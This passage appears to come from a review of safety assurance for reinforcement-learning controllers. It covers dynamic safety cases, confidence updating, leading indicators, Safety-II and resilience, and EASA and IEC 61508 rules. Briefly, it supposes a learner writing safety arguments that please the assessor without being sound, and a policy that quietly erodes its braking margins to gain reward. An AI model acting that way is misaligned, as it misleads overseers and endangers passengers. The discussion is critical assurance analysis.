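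A larger gap is that the four claims do not show that the system is always in one of these situations. For example, the shuttle that forgot about wet leaves over a dry summer has an unsafe installed policy in autumn, but it has not detected this, so it neither corrects the policy nor parks. Bragg and Habli recognise that failing safe depends on the system detecting that it can no longer operate safely, and they discuss monitoring as an open challenge. The argument should include a fifth claim that the system detects an unsafe configuration in time.

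### Could a learner write its own safety case?

Bragg and Habli also ask how far a learning system should be allowed to create or update its own safety case, because people may be unable to follow its decisions, just as the developers of the Go program AlphaGo could not explain many of its moves. If the system produced its own argument and evidence, the safety case could change as fast as the policy. They call this "an idealised, though highly contentious" version of a dynamic safety case.

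It wouldn't matter who wrote some parts of a safety case. If a learner supplies a mathematical proof that its new policy satisfies a stated property, a small, trusted program can check every step. Rushby imagined similar software, which would generate a checkable certificate with each new behaviour.

Other parts have no such checker, so someone has to judge whether the list of hazards is complete and whether the simulator resembles the road. If the learner's reward depended on staying in service, training would favour arguments that satisfied the assessor, whether or not they were sound. A learner could reasonably draft these parts, but an independent person would still have to try to refute them.

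### What is a failure-free record worth?

Updating confidence from data sounds straightforward, and for an unchanging policy it nearly is. Let $p$ be the probability that a journey ends in a dangerous failure. Suppose the engineers begin with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ journeys without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

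$$(n+1)(1-p)^n.$$

The value $u$ that $p$ stays below with 95% probability then satisfies

$$(1-u)^{n+1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}.$$

For 1,000 failure-free journeys, the bound $u$ is about 0.3%. If the policy changed after journey 900 and only the later journeys count, $n$ is 100 and $u$ rises to about 2.9%, even though the shuttle has still completed 1,000 journeys without a failure.

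The engineers can count the first 900 journeys only if they have a reason to think those journeys are informative about the new policy. The best reason would be that the update, like the added braking rule for wet leaves, can change the shuttle's behaviour only in conditions the engineers can identify. A proof that the new policy never brakes later than the old one would also help, but the engineers would still have to rule out new dangers, such as braking so hard that passengers fall.

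Suppose they are only 90% sure that the update left $p$ unchanged, and would return to the uniform prior if it did change $p$. On the first morning, the 95% bound is 50%, because there is a 10% chance that $p$ changed and, if it did, a 50% chance that it is now above 50%, which together give the remaining 5%. After 100 failure-free journeys, the bound is back to about 0.3%.

That recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the bad policies allowed by a uniform prior are so unreliable that they would have failed within 100 journeys. A learning update is more likely to cause a smaller increase in the failure rate. If it raised the rate from one in 10,000 journeys to one in 1,000, the new policy would still have a 90% chance of completing 100 journeys without a failure.

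### Warnings before an accident

Accidents are too rare to show whether last night's update made the policy more dangerous. A fleet of 100 shuttles that just met the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would have one about every 1,000 days. If an update made the policy ten times as dangerous, the operator would wait 100 days on average for the first failure, and by then the fleet would have installed about 100 more policies.

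Accident counts are lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened. A leading indicator shows growing risk before an accident happens. For the shuttle, it could be the number of close approaches, meaning moments when an emergency stop would leave less than 5 metres. If the fleet normally has 100 of these a day, chance alone would seldom take the count above 130, so an update that doubled it to 200 would be obvious by the first evening.

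Habli is optimistic about finding such warnings. He writes that almost all theories of safety indicate that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or low on someone's list of priorities.

However, a leading indicator is useful only if it rises and falls with the risk, and learning can change that relationship. Suppose the old policy had one collision for every 100,000 close approaches. A new policy has half as many close approaches, but one in 20,000 ends in a collision, perhaps because they now happen at blind corners. The indicator has improved even though the risk of a collision is 2.5 times as high. The operator could discover this from the data only by waiting for collisions, which the indicator was meant to avoid.

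Bragg and Habli concede that choosing leading indicators requires the ability to understand, explain and constrain what the learner does. That ability is limited. The Australian construction industry had similar trouble linking its positive performance indicators to safety outcomes, even though it was measuring people, whom managers can question.

A perfect record can also be a sign that the measurement is faulty. Rushby mentions a Bayesian result in which more failure-free tests can reduce confidence in the check that decides whether a test has passed. If the shuttles record no close approaches for a month, the operator should probably inspect the sensors.

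### What have engineers built?

Engineers have built parts of what is needed to keep a safety case up to date while the system runs, mostly for systems that don't use reinforcement learning. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for developing self-adaptive software together with its assurance case. Its developers evaluated it on systems from different domains. They assumed that the controlled system and its requirements were correct, and focused on the software that decides how to adapt.

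Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, demonstrated the updating of confidence in a driving simulator. Their example was a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. For each claim, they record belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. After $r$ good observations and $s$ bad ones,

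$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

This corresponds to the uniform prior in the journey example. In tests before use, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of only 0.001. Herd and colleagues then added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

During the simulated drive, a program judged ten camera frames at a time. A frame was bad if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Good frames raised belief in the network's performance gradually, while bad frames lowered it at once. In the simulation, belief dropped as intended when the network missed several cones, then slowly recovered. Ordinary Bayesian updating reacts much less to a failure after a long good record. For example, one failure in the 1,000 journeys would raise the bound only from 0.30%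 to 0.47%.

The drawback is that the result no longer follows from the counts by Bayes' rule, so an assessor can't treat it as an ordinary probability and compare it with a numerical safety target. The indicator also relies on the position of every cone, which the simulator supplied but a real car would not have. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never produce a bad frame, so belief in its performance would rise, even though the original evidence was that it finds 95.66% of them. Driving along a motorway with no cones would also raise belief, because a frame without cones counts as good. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning and validation.

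A reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would probably have noticed the problem with the empty motorway. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe Assurance 2.0 as their more rigorous and sceptical approach to safety cases. Reviewers ask how much a piece of evidence adds to their belief in a claim, and whether it would support the opposite claim as well. An excellent network and a useless one produce the same good frames on an empty road, so those frames add nothing to a reviewer's belief that the network works.

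Assurance 2.0 also separates what engineers measured from what they want to conclude, and requires them to justify the step between the two. If the fleet had no close approaches this week, for example, the engineers must justify concluding that the policy keeps a safe distance. Reviewers can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument, and the engineers must refute it or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance, and defeaters are a defence against both.

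Bloomfield and Rushby say that when a safety argument is finished, nobody should be able to conceive of new information that would change the judgment. This is a hard standard to meet for a shuttle that learns every night, because it might brake late after tomorrow's update. An argument about something fixed, such as the monitor or the procedure for accepting updates, could meet the standard more easily. Bloomfield and Rushby still want engineers to update safety cases frequently and with more automation, though they describe some of the tools as immature.

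Researchers have also begun to automate the safety argument itself. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that covers design, operation and later changes to the system. They built the design part for an imagined robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. Whenever an engineer saves changes to the list of properties, the software runs a model checker and updates the corresponding part of the safety argument with the results.

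This removes a tedious source of mistakes, but it only keeps the argument consistent with the model. In the example, the model gives the robot a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move because the engineers entered that number. The part of the framework that runs during operation would compare such assumptions with real data and reopen a claim if confidence fell below, say, 0.95. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave that part to future work, along with components that learn.

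Other recent publications also suggest that the field has more designs than results. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which is about robots that share a workspace with people, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) say that practical applications remain scarce. The tool in *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* links claims to safety indicators so that developers can see when new evidence has invalidated a claim. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint has been violated, not how likely failure is. It adds that the context can also be uncertain, such as whether conditions count as rain or night.

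*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the obstacles to using dynamic safety cases on a large scale: too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards. Zheng and colleagues still count combining evidence and certifying a system throughout its life among open research problems.

### Who checks the figures and approves the changes?

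*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of machine learning in production, mostly outside safety-critical control. It found many prototypes but fewer realistic evaluations. The studies rarely connected signals from running systems to people accountable for acting on them.

That connection would be hard to maintain for the shuttles. Suppose each of the 100 shuttles monitors 200 claims, and each claim produces a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Engineers would receive 20 urgent tasks a day from false alarms alone. Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, which would reduce the false alarms. But if the operator waited three days to see whether a drop persisted, the fleet would have installed three more policies by then.

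They also expect that regulators may prefer periodic summaries and audit trails to live data. That is sensible for a policy that changes once a year, but with nightly updates, a quarterly summary would cover about 90 policies that had already been used to carry passengers.

It is also unclear who may approve a revised safety case. When one of Habli's rules deletes part of an argument, the remaining argument differs from the one the authority accepted, and he doesn't specify whether the approval still stands. Abeywickrama and colleagues would automate low-impact revisions and reserve manual work for high-stakes ones, but someone has to decide which revisions are low-impact.

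A workable division would let programs restrict the shuttle immediately, for instance by lowering its speed, but require a person to approve anything that relaxes a restriction, unless the authority has approved that kind of change in advance. If the shuttle received a new policy every night, a person would then have to approve one every night. An operator would soon want a program to approve the policies instead, and the authority would have to judge that program.

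This might be more manageable, because the approving program can stay the same for years while the policies change. Engineers could test it by submitting deliberately faulty policies. If it rejected all of 300 varied examples, they could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of such policies. That figure would apply only to the kinds of fault they had thought to include, so a policy that had lost the ability to handle wet leaves might still pass if none of the 300 resembled it.

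## Can Safety-II serve as a basis for certification?

Driving examiners, like a program that approves policies, can test for only some faults. An examiner watches a bus driver for an hour or so and grants a licence based on the driver's ability to cope, without trying to predict what that driver will do on every future shift. Bragg and Habli suggest that a learning controller adjusts to circumstances as a skilled operator does. If so, perhaps an assessor could approve a shuttle on the same grounds.

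### Does a policy adjust as a driver does?

In some respects, Safety-II can serve as a basis for certifying systems that use reinforcement learning. Human drivers and learned policies both improve through feedback and trade speed against comfort and risk, and nobody can write out the skill of either as a list of rules. A policy may even find a safer way of driving that no person had considered. Bragg and Habli warn that excessive constraints might reduce safety. For instance, a shuttle that had to brake for every obstacle might stop on a level crossing because of a plastic bag.

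But suppose a passenger collapses between stops. A human driver would abandon the timetable because the passenger matters more. The shuttle's reward covers only progress, smooth driving and collisions, so a policy that carried on to the next stop would score at least as well as one that pulled over. Detecting the collapse with a camera would not change this unless the engineers also included it in the reward. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the "semantic gap". They attribute it partly to the transfer of decisions from people to a system that lacks their understanding of context.

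Drivers and networks also differ in how they respond to unfamiliar situations. A driver who meets thick smoke recognizes that it is unusual, slows down and radios the depot. A network outputs an acceleration for any input, however little it resembles the training data. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it will miss some of them. Burton and McDermid conclude that when something relevant is entirely missing from a model, the remedy has to come from outside the system.

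Drivers also answer for their choices. They can explain a decision, lose their licence or go to prison. If a policy makes a bad choice, only the people who built, approved or operated it can answer for it. So one reason for trusting drivers with so much discretion doesn't apply to the policy, however well it brakes.

The driving test works partly because the examiner can assume that candidates already know a lot about the world. Anyone old enough to take the test knows that children run after balls, for example, so an hour on ordinary roads also indicates how they would drive on other roads. A reinforcement learning policy could pass the same test without having learned this.

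People don't always adjust in a safe direction either. *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) mentions drivers who drive faster after getting better brakes because they can brake harder. The shuttle that got new brakes in spring similarly learned to brake later. An assessor who sees a controller adjust to its circumstances still has to find out whether the adjustment makes anyone safer.

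### Does resilience guarantee safety?

Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, argued that it does: "If an organisation is resilient, then it is also safe." His reason is that nothing can succeed and fail at the same time, so more successes must mean fewer failures. This is true only if the number of attempts stays the same. If $N$ journeys include $F$ failures, the number of successes is

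$$S = N - F.$$

If an operator doubles its service from 1,000 to 2,000 journeys a day and daily failures rise from one to two, daily successes also rise, from 999 to 1,998.

Even with a fixed number of journeys, danger can grow without showing up in the count. At 6 metres per second, the original shuttle needs 9 metres to stop. Policy A always starts braking 11 metres from an obstacle. Policy B starts the same way, but each month it learns to brake a quarter of a metre later, which saves a little time.

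| Month | Journeys completed, both policies | Margin under policy A (metres) | Margin under policy B (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | all | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | all | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | all | 2.0 | 0.5 |

If the brakes wear and their deceleration falls from 3 to 2.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 10.2 metres to stop. Under policy A, it stops 0.8 metres short of the obstacle. Under policy B, after six months, it hits the obstacle at about 1.9 metres per second. Worn brakes would have caused a collision under policy B at any time from the fourth month on, even though the shuttle was completing every journey, slightly faster than under policy A.

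Hollnagel could reasonably reply that a resilient operator would have noticed the shrinking gap, since he describes a resilient organisation as one that recognises when everyday operations are close to the margins and pulls back. *RAG*, the epilogue to *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, also rejects counting outcomes such as accidents as a measure of resilience. But, as on the hospital ward, knowing that half a metre is too little requires hazard analysis.

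*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends testing a system across its whole stated operating range, including faults, and not only for success in normal conditions. It also recommends linking each recorded event to the amount of use and the system version. Doing this for policy B's record would show that the six months of success came from a series of different policies, and that the latest has the smallest margin.

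### Four abilities as four claims

Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid is a questionnaire about an organisation's abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. People who know the organisation rate each ability on a six-point scale from "excellent" to "missing", based on how things typically work rather than how badly they have recently gone. *RAG*, a chapter of *Safety-II in Practice*, says the questions always need some rewording to suit the organisation.

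An assessor would need more than rewording, because no test result can contradict a rating of "excellent". For the shuttle, the four abilities could become claims like these:

| Ability | Claim | Evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | In all permitted conditions, the shuttle stops short of any obstacle that appears at least 14 metres ahead | Track tests with dummies, some of them designed by people independent of the developers | The shuttle touches a dummy |
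| Monitor | The operator detects within a day any update that cuts a stopping margin by 0.5 metres | Trials in which assessors slip degraded policies into a test fleet | A degraded policy runs for more than a day unnoticed |
| Anticipate | The operator assesses every announced change to the route before a shuttle meets it | The operator's records, compared with public notices of roadworks and events | Shuttles drive through announced roadworks that nobody assessed |
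| Learn | An update that corrects one fault leaves every tested stopping margin at 1.5 metres or more | The full set of tests after each update, with wet leaves included even in midsummer | Any margin falls below 1.5 metres |

**Respond.** Hollnagel asks how complete the set of events is that an organisation is ready for. As with the shuttle's test trips, 3,000 varied tests without a failure would support an upper limit of one failure in 1,000, but only for tests of that kind. The independently designed tests come closest to measuring how the system handles surprises, but each new version needs new ones because developers can train the system for tests they have seen.

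**Monitor.** According to Hollnagel, organisations that don't understand their own workings well often choose leading indicators based on spurious correlations. The assessor can check for this on the track. If a policy that hits more dummies scores better on the operator's indicator, the indicator is no good.

**Anticipate.** This ability concerns developments beyond current operations, such as new legislation or changes in what customers need, and Hollnagel suggests measuring an organisation's time horizon in years. The policy's horizon is much shorter. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision one minute away has about 0.2% of its full weight in the return. The people who run the service therefore have to anticipate these developments themselves.

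**Learn.** Hollnagel says that learning requires frequent opportunities, similar events and a way to confirm that learning has happened. The shuttle has plenty of ordinary stops to learn from but hardly any emergencies with worn brakes. He also says that a change in the wrong direction means the organisation has learned the wrong lesson. Policy B learned the right lesson every month if its reward is the measure, so the test of what it has learned must use something else.

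None of the distances in these claims came from the grid. The 14 metres, for example, are the shuttle's stopping distance on wet leaves plus a margin. The grid doesn't supply a pass mark either. Hollnagel says that resilience engineering can't prescribe a balance among the abilities, since a fire brigade, for instance, needs to respond more than to anticipate. That is sensible advice for a manager, but an assessor still has to decide whether to approve a shuttle that responds very well but whose operator does little to anticipate problems.

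### Is it the policy or the service that is resilient?

Engineers and safety researchers use "resilience" to mean different things. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines it as a system's ability to keep operating after a fault or error. A shuttle that keeps driving safely after losing one of its two distance sensors is resilient in this sense. Burton and McDermid, like Woods, use the word only for coping with unforeseen events. They look for resilience in the technology and its users, in management, and in regulation, because they think technical measures alone can't reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

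A more adaptable policy can make the whole service less resilient. Suppose the shuttle's brakes weaken slowly and the policy compensates by braking earlier. The mechanics would investigate if the shuttle started stopping too close to things, but it doesn't, so neither they nor the passengers notice the problem. By the time the policy can no longer compensate, the brakes are nearly useless. A less adaptable shuttle that parked itself and called the depot would have annoyed its passengers, but the mechanics would have replaced the brakes months earlier.

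A warehouse robot's accident shows how a hazard can arise between components that each work as designed. *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2023) examines mobile robots that carry goods between human pickers. The researchers interviewed six operators and five supervisors or managers, watched the work for several hours, and modelled it with FRAM, Hollnagel's tool for studying ordinary work. As safeguards, the robots had a stored map of permanent obstacles and a laser scanner that made them turn or stop for anything else in their path. Nobody interviewed could recall a collision, and everyone trusted the robots to keep their distance.

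Then one of the robots drove down a staircase. Luckily, no one was nearby. Staff had rearranged the racks without moving the codes that robots use to reset their position, so after a reset the robot's position on its map was wrong. It headed for a door that was normally shut but was being kept open for ventilation during the Covid-19 pandemic. The scanner didn't register the open doorway as an obstacle, and it wasn't designed to scan downward.

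The collision-free record was accurate, but it gave no information about stairs. Adriaensen and colleagues attribute the fall to a combination of ordinary variations rather than to inadequate robot design. That seems to understate the role of design, since a downward-facing sensor or a gate across the stairs would have prevented the fall whatever had sent the robot there. They also analysed the incident after it happened, so their analysis shows that FRAM can describe such a combination, but not that an analyst would have found it beforehand.

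In *Resilience Potentials for Health and Safety Management in Cobot Applications*, Adriaensen, Bernabei and colleagues (2023) applied a version of Hollnagel's grid to 15 companies whose staff work alongside robots. The companies concentrated on the safety of the machine, relied heavily on the manufacturer's data, and paid less attention to the setting in which they used it. The study confirmed that the grid can identify areas for improvement, but this does not show that companies with better ratings have fewer injuries.

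Resilience doesn't always serve safety, either. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) includes a FRAM-based analysis of an autonomous delivery service. The main goal is to continue the service as much as possible with the least disruption and damage, and the recovery procedures include compensating customers. These are reasonable business goals, but in a snowstorm, continuing the service may be incompatible with avoiding damage, and an assessor would want to know in advance which has priority.

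### What FRAM can offer an assessor

Grabbe, Gales and colleagues used FRAM to compare a human driver with an automated car when overtaking on a rural road. They divided the manoeuvre into following, swerving out, passing, merging and getting back in lane, and estimated how much each function involved would vary. They based the estimates for drivers on interviews and a driving simulator, but had to rely on expert judgement for automation because there was so little data.

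They concluded that automation would vary significantly more than a human driver overall, and advised against automating the whole manoeuvre. They recommended that people do most of the perceiving and deciding, that automation handle most of the physical control, and that the two share 12% of the functions. This division is probably out of date, because it relies on experts' estimates from 2021, which are a poor guide to what cars can do in 2026.

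Their proposal for testing remains more convincing. An assessor would first test the functions in which automation seems riskiest, such as observing oncoming traffic. If the car failed, the assessor would reject it without running any other tests. This would save effort and might direct attention to interactions that a list of component failures leaves out. Someone would still have to define what counts as failing.

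The model partly agreed with accident records. Its most variable stage was passing, and an earlier study found that 48% of overtaking accidents happen at that stage. But the analysts couldn't use it to confirm the role of inattention in accidents, because they hadn't included attention as a separate function. FRAM models share this limitation with fault trees, which also contain only what analysts put in them.

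Such a model is also hard to prove wrong. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, noted that nobody had formally tested the method's reliability and validity. In later slides, Grabbe (2023) calls FRAM models only partly falsifiable, because the interactions between functions are difficult to prove empirically, and says that analysts can calibrate such a model rather than validate it. An assessor can use the model to choose tests, but should be reluctant to accept it as evidence that the shuttle would pass them.

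Safety-II has had more influence in health care. *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple?* (Leistikow and Bal, 2020) reports that Dutch federations of hospitals, professionals and patients have made it one of three pillars of a national patient safety strategy. Some results are encouraging. In *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, researchers observed how emergency department staff varied in their work, identified the best practices, and introduced changes that staff readily adopted.

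Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, are more cautious, and warn that enthusiasm is driving adoption without rigorous evaluation. They applied FRAM and an older method for predicting human error to the care of patients who deteriorate after surgery. They think analysts can use either method with a Safety-I or a Safety-II outlook. Both health care studies were about clinical staff, not learning machines. Research on people working with AI hasn't filled the gap. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) finds that current studies mainly measure task performance and reliance on AI, and calls for direct measures of resilience.

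### Where would the threshold come from?

These studies support the view that Safety-II helps people manage a system in operation but doesn't give assessors a threshold for acceptable safety. A supporter of Safety-II could object that a threshold for failures ignores the accidents that adaptation prevents. Whether it does depends on which failures the threshold covers.

Suppose a fixed policy causes two serious collisions per million hours. A learner avoids three-quarters of these but causes 0.5 collisions per million hours of a new kind, perhaps because it passes cyclists differently, so its total is one per million hours. The learner would fail a rule against introducing any new hazardous behaviour, and Bragg and Habli's claim about safe reconfiguration contains such a rule. But the learner would meet a limit of 1.5 serious collisions of any kind per million hours, while the fixed policy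 would not. A limit on total harm therefore gives credit for adaptation without counting successes.

The exchange may still be unfair to the cyclists, who now bear a risk so that others can be safer. Bragg and Habli rightly ask for a fair distribution of risks and benefits among the people affected. Neither a total collision rate nor a count of successful journeys can show whether a system achieves that.

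Safety-II is more useful for addressing another weakness of failure rates, which is that they describe only the conditions in which engineers measured them. Two shuttle services could have the same rate this year even if only one operator would notice worn brakes or a shrinking safety margin. The claims about responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning can reveal this difference before anyone is hurt.

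*On the Meaning of AI Safety*, a paper from the University of York, describes safety both as freedom from unacceptable risk and as protection from it. Protection is meant to produce that freedom, and often comes from constant technological and social adjustment. On this account, adjustment is a means, so an assessor has to judge it by the risk that remains. Habli has moved towards assessing the whole system since 2018, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to assuring AI.

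An assessor could therefore reasonably refuse to certify a shuttle service that meets the limit on collisions if its operator fails the monitoring test, because nobody would know when the shuttles stopped meeting the limit. But a service that exceeds the limit should not get a certificate even if it passes all four tests of resilience.

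## What do regulators and standards now allow?

Whether an assessor may certify a learned controller depends mostly on whether it can change after approval. Authorities can forbid changes while the controller is in service, authorise a bounded set of changes in advance, or assess each new version before anyone relies on it.

As of December 2026, none of the main regimes for aircraft, industrial equipment, road vehicles or medical devices approves open-ended runtime learning in a safety-critical role. They differ in how much change they allow short of that, and in how binding their documents are. Laws bind developers directly, while standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or authority requires them. Drafts and concept papers are not binding, though they are often the best guide to what an authority will ask for. Most documents on AI in aviation are still drafts or concept papers.

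### Aviation rules out learning in service

*Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in May 2023, describes learning during operation as incompatible with current certification processes. EASA expects that allowing it would require large changes to the regulations.

In the roadmap, EASA also distinguishes determinism from predictability and notes that people often confuse the two. EUROCAE's web page *WG-114*, about the group writing the industry's machine learning standard, still attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but the group's draft covers only frozen models, which can be deterministic.

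In Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, EASA limited how critical a learned component could be. Airborne software has assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only up to level C, because nobody yet had an accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives at levels A and B. It limited unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, to level D. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later issue.

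In November 2025, EASA turned part of this guidance into a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will later extend it to reinforcement learning. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers must train offline and introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change. Organisations must also monitor the system in service for deviations and emerging risks.

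Suppose a company trains a network by supervised learning to help pilots brake while taxiing. Under the proposal, the company could record taxiing data over a winter, retrain the network and submit the result as version 2, but it could not let each aircraft retrain its own network overnight at the gate. If the company had used reinforcement learning instead, the proposal would not cover any version of the network.

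The proposal isn't law yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to each part of aviation. EASA's list of regulations to amend ranges from aircrew and air traffic controller licensing to aerodromes and ground handling. In the meantime, developers need conditions written for particular kinds of project. EASA published the first such "special condition" for machine learning in April 2022, and according to the 2023 roadmap, some assistance systems for general aviation were already being certified under it.

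The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits than EASA does. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every policy that is a large neural network, frozen or not. EASA accepts that some of a system's processing may remain unexplained, and asks developers to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

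Reinforcement learning may need much less new regulation when it is used only as a design tool. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. A developer could therefore use a learning program to find good braking settings, write them as a readable rule, and verify the rule by conventional methods. The aircraft would then carry no learned policy, but it would also lose any advantage that policy had over the rule.

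### Reinforcement learning reaches the draft guidance

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Developers of frozen reinforcement learning policies can therefore now consult draft guidance, but not yet a proposed rule. EASA's announcement doesn't mention learning in operation, so it gives no sign that the agency has softened its position.

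*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes a proposal called "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, without giving credit for accidents the system prevents. Under the proposal, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. A dedicated EASA board would decide whether to grant the reduction, which would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a set minimum level.

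Like a limit on total harm, this gives credit for accidents avoided. It also changes direction from 2024, when EASA allowed no reduction of assurance levels for items inside a machine learning component, though it promised to revisit that restriction with experience.

The idea is awkwardly circular. A lower assurance level means less evidence that the system works, but the developer needs good evidence to show a net benefit in the first place. Suppose a warning system seems to prevent ten accidents for every one it causes. If the developer has overestimated the number prevented by a factor of 20, the system does more harm than good, and the lighter assurance makes that mistake harder to catch. The argument in favour is that if the system really does prevent ten accidents for each one it causes, requiring more evidence delays its use, and the accidents it would have prevented happen in the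 meantime.

The blog post also says that developers could gain service experience through "shadow operations", in which the AI runs alongside the real system without controlling it. This should work well for a network that recognises runways, because the camera sees the same runway whether or not the network is in charge. It works less well for a controller. If the shuttle's policy runs in shadow on a bus, the human driver might start braking 12 metres from an obstacle when the policy would have kept going. From then on, the recording shows how the policy responds to a bus that is already slowing down, but not how it would handle the much shorter gap it would have created.

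The draft also proposes delegated oversight, in which an independent system would replace the human overseer, much as the monitor seems to do in runtime assurance. If EASA keeps this idea, developers of learned controllers may find it more useful than the net safety benefit concept, because it lets them put their strongest evidence where the danger is.

### The standard that isn't finished

Aviation authorities usually leave much of the technical detail to industry standards. The standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and a joint committee has been working on such guidance since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the FAA, the first issue will cover only supervised, offline learning, up to level C. The committee excluded online learning to limit risk and left reinforcement learning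 to a second issue.

The slides gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE aims to finish its analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, and where the standard falls short, in June 2027. The first ballot on the main document drew about 1,800 comments, so an agreed standard for reinforcement learning is probably at least a couple of years away.

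In the slides, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which is another example of Hollnagel's bimodality. This rule is workable for a frozen network. For a network that keeps learning after deployment, the committee would have to specify whether the qualification applies to the weights before an update, the weights after it, or the learning process that changed them.

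The draft and EASA's 2024 paper both set the limit at level C for software in aircraft. But for air traffic control software, the slides describe a limit one grade higher than EASA said it would accept. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still not get approval in Europe, unless EASA raises its limit.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps learning in service. The roadmap is a plan of work and doesn't set requirements. The abstract of *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still refers to uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence, though the work behind that report ended in September 2024.

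Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approval before 2035 for systems that make decisions together with people. EASA's own roadmap is less firm. It calls 2035 a prediction based on the industry's forecasts, not a formal target, and notes that drone makers want to move faster. AI has also improved a great deal since 2023. Developers may well be ready long before 2035, in which case the unfinished rules and standards will hold back approval.

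### Does the main industrial standard ban AI?

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, does not prohibit AI, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Part 3 of the 2010 edition rates software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. From SIL 2 upwards, it rates dynamic reconfiguration and the use of artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended". The shuttle's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would put its braking at about SIL 2.

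The first entry covers using AI to forecast and correct faults. The second covers dynamic reconfiguration, which means moving a system's functions onto the remaining hardware after some of it has failed. Neither describes a learned controller, and engineers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they explain why and the assessor agrees. Still, the entries suggest that the committee distrusted safety systems that rearrange themselves, and an assessor could reasonably apply the same caution to a policy that updates its own weights.

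The standard's ordinary requirements are probably a bigger obstacle. Whenever engineers modify safety-related software, they have to analyse the impact of the change and repeat the verification it affects. This is sensible for a new version of a frozen policy, but a shuttle that learned every night would need 365 impact analyses a year, each for a change that no engineer had designed.

ISO and IEC addressed AI directly in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, which classifies uses of AI partly by their relation to the safety function. An AI component may make decisions within that function, or it may be outside the function and affect it indirectly, for instance by making a safety system act more often. The faster shuttle's learner belongs in the second group because its driving determines how often the emergency brake has to act.

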